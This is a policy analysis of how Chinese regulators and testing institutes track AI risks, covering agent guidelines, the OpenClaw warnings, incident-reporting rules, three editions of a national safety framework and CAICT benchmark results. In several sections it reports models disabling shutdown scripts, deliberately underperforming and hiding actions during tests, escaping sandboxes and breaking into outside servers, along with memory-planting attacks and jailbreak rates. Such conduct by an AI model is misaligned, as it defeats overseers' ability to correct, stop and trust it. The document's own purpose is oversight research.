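The guidelines also list "loss of operational control" among the security risks, next to data poisoning and privacy leaks. A CAC official used a similar phrase, "behavioral loss-of-control", in an interview translated in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The official attributed it to agents' high autonomy and wide permissions, and mentioned it together with unauthorised actions. Officials seem to mean an agent that exceeds its instructions, like the overeager bookkeeper above. This is much more ordinary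 than a system that copies itself and resists being switched off, though it could be an early sign of such behaviour.

For sensitive sectors, the guidelines envisage filing, testing and product recalls, with CAC and the sector's regulator deciding where agents may work. For everyday uses such as office work, they call for self-assessment and "information reporting" but don't explain what to report or to whom. They also propose voluntary credit ratings that would count against companies that conceal defects. The security chapter mostly uses verbs such as "explore", "study" and "improve", and it includes no fines. The State Council wants agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027, so the number of agents may grow faster than regulators' ability to monitor them.

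### From signal to notice: OpenClaw

Under Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law, when the risk of incidents rises, departments at provincial level or above must collect reports, ask specialists to estimate how likely an incident is and how much harm it could do, and then warn the public. The first notices about OpenClaw, the agent that spread across China in early 2026, illustrate this process.

The first visible signal came from a private cybersecurity firm, Wiz, which on Monday 2 February disclosed a flaw in Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw bots, that had exposed private data on thousands of people. MIIT published its warning in its database that Thursday, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel. The ministry urged users to close unnecessary access from the internet, check the agent's permissions and tighten their handling of passwords and other credentials.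 Wiz's discovery may have prompted the warning, but MIIT's staff may already have been looking at the program.

By March, downloads of OpenClaw were surging and the major Chinese cloud platforms offered to install it with one click, according to *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026). On 10 March CNCERT issued its own alert, calling the default security settings "extremely fragile". TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) lists the dangers in the alert, including stolen credentials, malicious plugins and the accidental deletion of data. Several medium- and high-severity vulnerabilities were already public. CNCERT also reported that careless installation and use had already caused serious security risks, according to Yicai's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*.

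CNCERT advised users to install plugins only from trusted sources, turn off automatic updates and apply security patches promptly, CGTN reported. Three days later, a state research centre for industrial information security adapted the warning for factories, where companies had begun to use OpenClaw in design and production. GMT8 Press' *National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center* (2026) quotes the centre's concern about OpenClaw's blurred "trust boundaries" and lasting memory.

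Wiz had published its findings, anyone could examine OpenClaw's code, and the downloads were publicly visible, so none of this required a confidential report from a developer. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the compulsory channels work.

MIIT later issued a similar notice about a foreign product, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. On 8 July it warned through its database that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 contained a "backdoor" that could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent. The business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026) reports the advice to uninstall those versions or upgrade. The notice concerned the data the software could send and did not assess the model's capabilities. Like the OpenClaw notices, it was advisory and did not require users to act.

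### Deceived testers and laboratory accidents

Suppose a developer finds, some months after launch, that its model recognised the filing tests and behaved better during them than it does with customers. The company's assessment is now misleading, but neither the duty to report incidents nor the duty to report vulnerabilities would make it tell CAC. The model has not damaged any network, so there is no incident, and an outsider cannot use the deception to break into anything, so it is hard to call it a vulnerability. The only text that might require a report is the phrase "other risks" in Article 24.

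The filing rules exempt models that a company does not release, but the incident measures apply to anyone who owns or manages a network in China. If an unreleased model wrecked the laboratory's own servers, the company might well have to report it. Near misses, however, are exempt. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox (an isolated environment for running risky software) during testing by the British AI Security Institute. If the same thing had happened at Moonshot's offices and an engineer had stopped the model before it did any damage, the company would not have had to report it.

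Many Chinese experts would not be alarmed by this. According to Geopolitechs, they think American scenarios of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access or shut it down. If they are right, the failures that still occur will look like ordinary security incidents, and the serious ones will be reported under the four-hour rule. But Kimi K3 got past a sandbox, which is a restriction of this kind. Officials who hear only about failures that cause damage cannot tell how often the restrictions fail harmlessly.

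Once a model does harm outside the laboratory, the victim's report becomes the state's main source of information. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A Chinese platform in that position would have to report a serious intrusion within four hours. It is less clear whether the agents' developer would also have to report it, although companies must tell the police immediately about suspected crimes. Officials can also summon the head of a company whose network poses "relatively significant security risks", even if nothing has gone wrong yet, but someone must first alert them to the risk.

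Vulnerability reports can miss dangerous AI capabilities. In September 2026 programmers in California announced that they had used AI to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which could have compromised millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app (AFP, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026). Under the 2021 rules WeChat's owner, Tencent, would have two days to report the flaw after learning of it. The required details all concern the flawed product, so Tencent could complete the report without naming the AI model that helped find the flaw, and MIIT might not learn that a model could help build such an attack.

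## How the national safety framework sorts and grades risks

The AI Safety Governance Framework sets out what experts brought together by the state think could go wrong with AI, whereas filings and incident reports come from companies. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 has published an edition every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week. Its yearly changes to the list of risks give a rough record of what these experts have started to worry about.

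| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Grading | A proposal to grade AI systems | Five levels of risk | Measures matched to the level of risk |
| Loss of control | A possibility for the future | A possible sudden leap in intelligence; a new principle | Signs of self-improvement; reported cases of disobedience |
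| Main additions | | Open-weight models, jobs, weapons knowledge | Agents, robots, autonomous cyberattacks |

### Three classes of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks in two classes of 13. Inherent risks come from the technology and its supply chain. A model may output false information, an attacker may poison its training data, or a foreign government may cut off the supply of chips. Application risks come from how people use AI, such as typing state secrets into a chatbot or asking it for help with a weapon.

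The 2025 edition added derivative risks, which are the wider effects of using AI on a large scale. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists job losses, pressure on energy supplies and harm to education as examples.

A single product can carry all three kinds of risk. If a hospital chatbot outputs a made-up dose, that is an inherent flaw. If a nurse gives the dose without checking it, the flaw becomes an application risk. If hospitals then train fewer pharmacists because the chatbot seems good enough, the loss of expertise is a derivative risk. An engineer can find the first problem in a laboratory, but finding the second requires monitoring the hospital, and the third may take years to appear in employment figures. The framework therefore covers far more than any one regulator could monitor, and far more than the 31 risks in the filing standard.

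It also pairs each risk with countermeasures, and some of the pairings in the first edition were odd. The countermeasure for AI-assisted cyberattacks was to protect models from interference and tampering, which would not help the victims of an attack. The countermeasure for AI that becomes uncontrollable was emergency controls on systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. Those controls might help if the dangerous system were running a power station, but not if it were still in its developer's laboratory.

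The second edition had a similar problem with open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks, including the danger that criminals could use them to train malicious models. The edition proposed only to strengthen the assessment of flaws that spread from one model to others, a response Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes the problem more exactly. It notes that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that developers cannot fix every downloaded copy. It also criticises closed models because their safeguards are hard for outsiders to audit.

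### Five levels, and a power company

Version 1.0 sorted risks but did not rank them. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which has four risk levels and different rules for each.

However, the first edition proposed a state register of AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" passed a threshold. Such a register could have identified the few most powerful models, which the filing procedure cannot do.

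The 2025 edition introduced five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on three factors:

- the scenario, meaning where and for what purpose people use the system
- its level of intelligence
- the scale of its use

Suppose a power company introduces an AI system in three stages. These grades are one plausible reading of the three factors:

| Stage | Scenario | Level of intelligence | Scale | Plausible level |
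|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers engineers' questions about equipment manuals | Power supply, advice only | Low | 20 engineers | Low or moderate |
| Recommends which circuits to switch, and a person decides | Power supply, advice on live operations | Medium | One city | Considerable |
| Switches circuits by itself | Power supply, direct control | High | A province of 50 million people | Major or extremely serious |

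Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as fairly high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". Its drafters want each sector's regulator to adapt it, so an energy regulator might grade the stages differently.

The company could use the same model at all three stages, because the grade depends mostly on how the model is used. Grading by use is sensible for a power company, but it works less well for a frontier model that nobody outside the laboratory has used. Such a model might be capable of breaking into the power grid without any company installing it there. Its level of intelligence would raise its grade, while its small number of users would lower it. State-backed laboratories instead set red and yellow lines for what a model can do.

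Ten days after publishing the 2025 edition, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scheme into a formal standard. According to SESEC, the standard's title refers to methods for grading AI "application", so the standard may well have the same limitation.

### Loss of control moves up the list

The drafters use the phrase "loss of control" for very different things, so it is a poor guide to how worried they are. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. In ordinary Chinese, *shikong* (失控) can mean that something no longer works as its rules or owners intend, or that people can no longer manage it.

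In Version 1.0 of the framework, "loss of control" includes failures that attackers or careless users cause in systems such as self-driving cars. Version 2.0 also warns of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might obtain it. In Version 3.0, the phrase can refer to a single robot malfunctioning in a warehouse.

The 2024 edition listed the more extreme scenario, in which AI escapes human control altogether, as the last of its 26 risks. It placed this scenario under ethics, just after the risk of changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education. It said that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people.

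A year later, the 2025 edition gave the scenario more prominence. It raised the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governance principle. A new appendix on trustworthy AI began by requiring that people keep the final decision at critical stages. It suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates. In an official commentary that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong wrote that the new edition had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

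The preface to Version 3.0 says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend in which models improve themselves recursively, with each improvement helping to produce the next. It cites no evidence for this trend. It raises the possibility that the speed and direction of the process could exceed what people can foresee and control, and it calls for vigilance.

The 2024 edition listed threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights as harms that need prompt action. The new edition adds threats to human survival and development, and calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks.

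Some of this language came from the leadership. The principle on loss of control now calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. Xi had used nearly the same words in Shanghai two months earlier. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes that passage as evidence that Beijing is willing to cooperate on AI risk. The principle therefore shows that the drafters followed the speech, but it is weak evidence of what they had concluded themselves.

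The changes to the risk list are better evidence, because they are much more specific than anything in the speech. The framework now classes AI that escapes human control altogether as a derivative risk, but it separately lists models that depart from expected behaviour as an inherent risk. Such models may take system privileges without permission, bypass safeguards, deceive testers, hide their capabilities or refuse instructions. Laboratories can already test for all of these behaviours, but would struggle to test for self-awareness or a desire for power.

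### Where the reported cases come from

Two boxes in Version 3.0 describe things that models have reportedly done. The first concerns unexpected autonomous behaviour and contains three cases:

- Some models, when told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and went on with their task.
- Others recognised that they were being tested, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done to get a better assessment.
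- Models trying to raise their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and into real systems outside.

The framework concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. The one-click control in the previous edition would be of little use if a model could disable it.

The second box covers cyberattacks that an AI system carries out by itself. Agents often have permission to use networks, run programs and change files. If their restrictions and monitoring are too weak, faulty reasoning can lead directly to a real attack. The box adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks during research and testing, and have broken out of test environments. According to the box, an agent could start an attack while pursuing a legitimate task because breaking in looks like the quickest way to finish. In a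 serious case, the attack could spread widely without warning.

The first box attributes its cases to "industry reports" and names no model, company or laboratory, but the break-in closely matches OpenAI's accident of July 2026. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model a hacking challenge before deployment. Bloch's *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* (2026) explains that the models used an unknown vulnerability to leave the test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers for information that would help them pass the test.

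If this is the incident in the box, an American company's disclosure appeared in a Chinese national framework less than two months later. China's intelligence service had used the same story earlier, in a public warning, translated by Sinocism, that readers' own phones and computers could be the next target.

OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) groups the accident with similar incidents involving models from Anthropic, Meta and China's Moonshot. Even the Moonshot case seems to have become public through foreigners, since Britain's AI Security Institute saw Kimi K3 get around a sandbox.

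The drafters may also have had Chinese evidence that they preferred not to publish. Chinese laboratories study deceptive models too, and naming a domestic company in a national document could embarrass it. But if the boxes rest mainly on foreign disclosures, Chinese officials would learn less when American companies published less, and they could miss the same behaviour in a Chinese model whose developer did not report it.

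### Agents and the plan for monitoring them

The new list has a separate section on agents, with four groups of risks. For example, if a company uses an agent to book staff travel, an attacker might steal the agent's login (identity and permissions), or the agent might misread a request and cancel every trip that month (reasoning and planning). A malicious add-on might feed it false prices (use of tools), or someone might plant a false instruction in its stored notes, which it would then follow for weeks (memory).

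Version 3.0 also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It takes up nine pages in the Chinese text, compared with three for the principles of grading and two for trustworthy AI. Regulators had published guidelines on agents four months earlier, in May 2026.

Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the new emphasis in a television interview, transcribed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that people's activities moved from the physical world into the virtual one in the internet era, but with agents, events in the virtual world also affect the physical one. The drafters apply the same concern to robots, with separate entries for errors in perception, physical damage, harm to people nearby and failures that spread through a group of machines.

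The fourth chapter covers governance, including a regulatory "sandbox" in which companies can try new products under supervision, with some tolerance for mistakes. This could help with monitoring, because officials would see a product while its developer was still changing it.

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft Version 3.0, described a three-layer plan for assessment in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. Testers are supposed to change the content and scope of the tests as the technology develops. If regulators put this into practice, it would be a clear improvement on a filing procedure in which the company may be the only tester.

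Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, told the same broadcaster that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Regulators also need to coordinate better where AI overlaps with data security and privacy. Wang's list of tests does not include dangerous-capability evaluations.

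The framework's first edition, in 2024, already called on providers to report incidents and vulnerabilities promptly. It also called on the authorities to track AI risks continuously, set up a system for sharing information about them and hold emergency drills. The 2025 incident measures made part of this binding.

### Who drafts it, and how much it counts

The CAC has guided the project throughout, but the bodies doing the work have changed. Jiang's *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (2025) reports that CNCERT, the computer emergency centre, organised the drafting of the second edition. For the third edition, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, along with unnamed institutes and companies. It does not mention CNCERT, which may have been among those left unnamed.

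None of the three editions is legally binding. Wen nevertheless thinks regulators can use the framework as a "benchmark" when they supervise companies, in the wording of the interview's English version, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen also expects companies that follow the advice to win more trust from their users. The argument about regulators is plausible, since a developer waiting for a filing number has little to gain from telling the CAC that its guidance is optional. But Wen is describing what officials could do, and a company can follow the easy parts of a long list of advice and ignore the rest.

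Geopolitechs has a more political explanation for the yearly editions. In its account, the CAC was in no hurry to make new binding law after its rules on generative AI, and having TC260 update the framework every year lets it keep its influence over AI policy without such law. Later events fit this explanation, including the choice of the CAC's own technical centre as a drafter in 2026. It also fits Wen's view, because guidance that regulators can hold against a company itself gives them influence.

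Sheehan and Singer considered whether the framework is meant for foreigners and concluded that its main audience is domestic. They point out that TC260 launched the 2025 edition at a cybersecurity event in China, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting the following week, and that the first edition had already led to Chinese standards. Foreigners could still be part of the audience, since the drafters issue the framework with an official English translation, and Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) presented the second edition to English-speaking readers.

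This last argument is the strongest reason to take the framework seriously. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and rules on labelling AI-generated content were in effect before the second edition came out. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States would.

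The framework has a much weaker record of leading to standards on extreme risks. The 2024 edition listed weapons and uncontrollable AI, but the filing standard that followed seven months later omits them. Labelling was easier to standardize because it served the CAC's existing work on online content and companies could comply by adding a mark to their output. A standard on loss of control would need tests that can detect when a model is hiding its abilities, as the models described in the first box of Version 3.0 do.

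## How CAICT and other industry-ministry institutes test models

In the filing procedure, companies mostly test their own models. CAICT, MIIT's research institute, has tested models itself since April 2024, when it launched its AI Safety Benchmark. It has since checked Chinese models for made-up facts, malicious code, flattery and weak resistance to attack. Developers choose whether to take part, and a bad result does not keep a model off the market.

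### How a company enters

For the 2026 round, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results afterwards. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, described the invitation in his newsletter, ChinAI. He picked out a test from each of the five categories:

- internal safety of AI: how safe coding models are
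- AI platforms: how trustworthy the platforms are on which companies develop large models
- AI applications: the safety of AI smartphones
- security work done with AI: how well agents automate it
- AI infrastructure: an "AI coding autonomy rate"

Only the first of these examples is clearly a safety test of a model. A phone maker could earn a certificate without CAICT learning anything about a frontier model, and the fourth test measures how useful AI is to defenders. Ding found the last one especially interesting. It presumably measures how much programming an AI system completes without human help. If so, it could give officials a rough idea of how much of its own work a developer has automated, which neither filings nor incident reports cover.

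CAICT recruits participants with the help of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group in which it has a leading role. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, concludes that this role probably gives CAICT a good deal of influence over companies. CAICT also drafts standards, so participating gives companies a chance to get to know the people who write them, and a certificate is useful in marketing. Participation is therefore voluntary in roughly the way that joining a trade association is, and a large developer would probably need a reason to refuse.

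No results from the June and July tests appear to be public. The benchmark's newest figures came out on 5 November 2026 and measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. CAICT tested 26 models, according to *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026), a brief item on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. On average the models gave in to the user 9.4 percent of the time, and the worst model did so 25.5 percent of the time.

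The average is misleading because fourteen of the 26 models scored above 10 percent, eleven scored below 5 percent, and only one fell in between. Apparently only some developers have dealt with the problem. The published summary does not name any of the models, so a hospital choosing a chatbot could not use it to avoid the worst one.

### Regular tests of changing subjects

Chinese organisations have started several safety benchmarks and then neglected them. For ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding checked three benchmarks in mid-2025. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, launched a safety test in September 2023 and last added models to it in January 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University released Flames in November 2023 and last updated its page that December. Only CAICT, which Ding called "the clear standout", was still publishing results, with new ones every quarter.

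Ding also thought that CAICT's tests were becoming narrower, though he later partly withdrew this criticism because he had missed its detailed tests of coding models. The first round, in April 2024, covered subjects such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images or other media, this time for their resistance to attacks. The next update, in May 2025, reported only on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

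CAICT tests models every few months, so it can notice new problems early. But the main subject of the tests has changed from attacks to hallucinations, then to coding and, by late 2026, to sycophancy, so outsiders cannot use the headline results to tell whether Chinese models are getting safer. If CAICT repeats its older tests privately, the ministry may know much more about this than the public does.

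### Fifteen coding models

CAICT's most informative published test covered models that write code. It included 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT released its ratings in July 2025 and the full results on 24 November, in a 58-page report on AI safety. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

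AI Safety in China summarises the results for three kinds of task:

| Task | Finding |
|---|---|
| Turning a written request into code | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| The same, with advanced attacks on the model's safeguards | Models refused less than 40% of requests |
| Rewriting existing code | Models resisted malicious requests 53.7% of the time |
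| Explaining code in words | Models made errors, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse |

These figures are poor for models that CAICT rated medium risk overall. If a non-expert can get working attack code in about one attempt in three, four independent attempts would succeed at least once about 80 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one request may refuse similar ones, but a determined user can also vary the request.

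The filing test could miss this weakness because most of its questions are about other subjects and the company asks them without trying to get around the safeguards. CAICT's test covers part of that gap, and CAICT warns in its report that coding models could make large autonomous cyberattacks possible.

CAICT tested only whether models supply attack code. Working code is of little use against a well-defended network unless the attacker can get in, avoid detection and adapt when something fails. State-backed laboratories have built harder tests of whether a model can carry out an attack. CAICT's results are also dated, because developers have replaced many of the models since July 2025 and agents can now run the code they write.

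Readers can infer little about each company from the published ratings. Eleven of the 15 models were rated medium or high risk. DeepSeek and Zhipu supplied only six of the 15, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been among the eleven. The distribution gives no minimum for DeepSeek or Zhipu. DeepSeek's two models, for example, could have been the two most dangerous or among the four safest.

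Neither ChinAI nor AI Safety in China mentions any order to repair or withdraw the two high-risk models.

### DeepSeek-R1 and other results under attack

CAICT also worked with Ant Group, the financial technology company behind the payment service Alipay, to test DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. According to ChinAI, the testers found that 6 percent of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk".

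The finding is new because a model can work through forbidden material in its reasoning and then give an acceptable answer. If a user asks about a banned book, for instance, R1 might recall the contents in its reasoning and then decline to discuss them. A tester who checked only the final answer would find nothing wrong, but a user who can see the reasoning has already read the forbidden material. The finding mainly concerns content control, but reading the reasoning could also help testers notice more serious dangers, such as a model planning to deceive someone.

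Ant was not a disinterested partner, because its affiliate Alibaba makes models that compete with DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so any laboratory with enough computing power could check the result by repeating the test.

CAICT's November report also describes an unnamed Chinese reasoning model, released in 2025, whose rate of harmful output rose 200 percent when testers tried to induce it to misbehave. In other words, the rate tripled, which could mean a rise from 1 percent on ordinary requests to 3 percent under attack, or from 20 percent to 60 percent. Without the starting rate, the figure shows only that the safeguards weakened under pressure.

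A team at Peking University found a different kind of flaw in R1, which ChinAI also describes. Certain inputs, including some that looked harmless, made the model reason endlessly, which an attacker could exploit to waste a provider's computing power. Naming R1 publicly was useful here because every company running the model could check its own service for the same weakness.

### What anonymity costs

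Most results in the November report are anonymous. One argument for anonymity is that it persuades companies to take part. A developer may stay away if it expects rivals to quote a bad score in their sales material, which would leave CAICT without results for its models. Aviation keeps reports of near misses confidential for a similar reason.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in this case. When Ding explains how CAICT gets companies to participate, he credits the Alliance and does not mention anonymity. The argument is also weaker for open-weight models, which CAICT can download and test without asking anyone. CAICT could have named all 15 coding models without losing access to any of them. Anonymity matters more for closed models and unreleased versions, which the state knows least about, because CAICT needs the developer's cooperation to test them.

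Although the names are hidden from the public, CAICT's staff know which two coding models were high risk and could tell the ministry. Another 2025 CAICT report, on AI governance, suggests that CAICT and the ministry are in close contact. Its four authors came from CAICT, the Alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI. They also read foreign research, such as a German study of attacks on models' safeguards, and reported that all 15 models in another test had hallucination rates above 10 percent.

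If the names do reach MIIT, the state loses little from anonymity. But customers cannot compare products, researchers cannot check CAICT's ratings, and foreign governments cannot treat the ratings as evidence, as they otherwise might. The CAC may not learn the names either, because CAICT has no evident duty to send it the results.

Voluntary participation is a bigger problem for monitoring than anonymity. A company worried about its strongest model can enter an older one or a phone assistant and get a certificate for that instead. The 26 models in the sycophancy test are few compared with all the filed services. They could still include every frontier model, but only CAICT can tell whether they do.

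### Where CAICT ranks loss of control

The November report also proposes prioritizing risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Risks that are severe, likely, and already present in current systems have high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries have medium priority, because they are likely but do relatively little damage.

CAICT gives loss of control "medium-low priority". It accepts that the harm would be very severe but considers it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. Risks from applications still at the experimental stage can rank even lower.

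This method can undervalue disasters. Suppose a data leak has a 90 percent chance of happening this year and would cost 1 million yuan, while an AI system escaping control has a 0.1 percent chance and would cost 1 trillion yuan. The expected loss is 900,000 yuan from the leak and 1 billion yuan from the escape, yet the leak would probably rank higher under CAICT's method. The method also gives risks lower priority when the technology is immature, which makes the problem worse because the best time to prepare for an uncontrollable system is before anyone has built it.

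CAICT could reply that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and that a testing institute should spend its time on things it can test. The report does recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. But the low ranking is probably harder to defend now, because ten months later the third edition of the national safety framework listed reported cases of disobedient models.

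Some of the report's evidence on extreme risks is also weak, and far less useful than its numbers on attack code. The report divides frontier risks into resistance to alignment and the development of self-awareness. As an example of self-awareness, it cites AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. But computers routinely exchange data in formats that people cannot read, and this does not require any awareness.

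AI Safety in China found it surprising that the report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about the importance of these risks. Part of the explanation may be that CAICT, like the CAC, lacks the scientists to test for them.

CAICT acknowledges in its report that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods, but that foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Because few of their test questions are about catastrophes, the ministry's institutes can test models competently and still give their superiors little warning of one.

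### Promises made through the Alliance

In December 2024 the Alliance published voluntary safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes them as largely mirroring the promises of companies elsewhere. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that 17 Chinese companies endorsed them.

There is no public sign that the signatories have reported on how they kept these promises. Chinese developers rarely disclose safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count of 857 releases since 2021, of which only 31 had published safety results. The count includes many models older than the commitments, and companies may have run tests that they did not publish. Still, it is hard to see what signing the commitments has added to public knowledge.

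The commitments could be more useful to the state than to the public. The Alliance has close ties to CAICT, which could ask each signatory for its test results and compare them with CAICT's own. This would require no new law, and the companies could hardly object to showing that they had kept their commitments. But there is no sign that CAICT has asked, and until it does, officials can mainly use the list to see which companies are willing to make promises.

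### A second benchmark

On 13 July 2026, while CAICT's round was under way, another body under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts to build a separate benchmark. This was the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which had warned factories about the agent OpenClaw in March. The centre argued that existing frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance and that industry needed a standardised testing platform to help it comply. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists six dimensions:

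- content safety
- value alignment, or whether the model's behaviour fits the values its makers want
- robustness
- fairness
- privacy protection
- trustworthiness

The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, and the filing standard also has 31 risks in five groups, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the lists are the same, the centre is building a tool to help companies prepare for the CAC's assessment. An outside tester would be harder to fool than a company's own staff, but the benchmark would also miss any risks that the filing standard leaves out.

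The centre's methods are more demanding than its list of risks. It plans to combine human oversight with stress testing and automated "fuzzing", in which software sends a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find the ones that make it fail. The aims include limiting hallucinations and data leaks and stopping jailbreaks. A company that has only tested its chatbot with a fixed list of questions would probably find new problems this way.

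It is less clear why one ministry needs two benchmarks. They could complement each other, with CAICT exploring new subjects each quarter and the centre providing a stable test for compliance. CAICT and the centre could also compete for the same companies, and a developer might then choose the easier certificate. The centre wants companies to help build its benchmark, which should make the test more realistic but also lets them influence the questions their models will later face.

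### From tests to a standard for companies

CAICT worked with 22 universities, research institutes and technology companies to draft an industry standard for how companies manage AI risk themselves. MIIT approved it in July 2026, and it took effect on 1 November. 宋 (2026), in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, reports that the standard gives companies a checklist of risks and templates for assessing and responding to them. The standard also calls for model audits, which are independent checks of how a system runs and what it produces. CAICT plans to try out the standard in finance, health care and other fields.

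If companies carry out these audits seriously, they will have records that an official could ask to see, including on systems that never went through CAICT's benchmark. But the standard is only recommended, and its grading scale suits ordinary business risks better than frontier ones. It grades risks as low, medium, high or severe. A small financial loss or minor damage to an organisation's reputation counts as low. A severe risk is one that could halt an organisation's key business, leak its critical data, cause it serious financial losses or ruin its reputation.

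The four grades do not match the five in the national safety framework, so a company that follows both documents has to grade the same system twice. The examples also describe harm to organisations and do not mention mass casualties. A company that considered only harm to its business could record a model's harmless escape from a sandbox as a low risk.

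## How state-backed laboratories test for dangerous capabilities

The filing rules and the industry standard for companies don't cover how much harm a model could do if somebody tried to misuse it or if it escaped control. Three Chinese organisations publish tests meant to measure this. Two are close to the state, and the third, Concordia AI, is an independent social enterprise that works with a state-funded laboratory and with developers.

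| Organisation | Tie to government | Main work | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mostly public funding; its director heads TC260's working group on AI safety | Technical reports of July 2025 and February 2026 | In its cyberattack test, a more capable attacker |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Shares researchers with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body | ForesightSafety Bench, February 2026 | Less safe behaviour |
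| Concordia AI | No formal tie | Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, with reports since the third quarter of 2025 | Greater risk |

### Environment, source and capability

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework together in 2025. The laboratory then applied it to real models in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The framework breaks each danger into three parts:

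- the deployment environment, meaning where the model runs and what it can reach
- the threat source, which may be a criminal, a careless user or the model itself
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen

A model that is good at finding mistakes in biological laboratory procedures saves time in a hospital where trained staff check its advice. If the same model is open to everyone as a chatbot, a terrorist who keeps failing to grow a pathogen could ask it what went wrong. The capability is the same in both cases, but the environment and the threat source are different.

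This method also works for a powerful model that nobody uses yet, because testers can measure its capabilities and then imagine the environments it might reach. The national safety framework's grading by use does not work for such a model.

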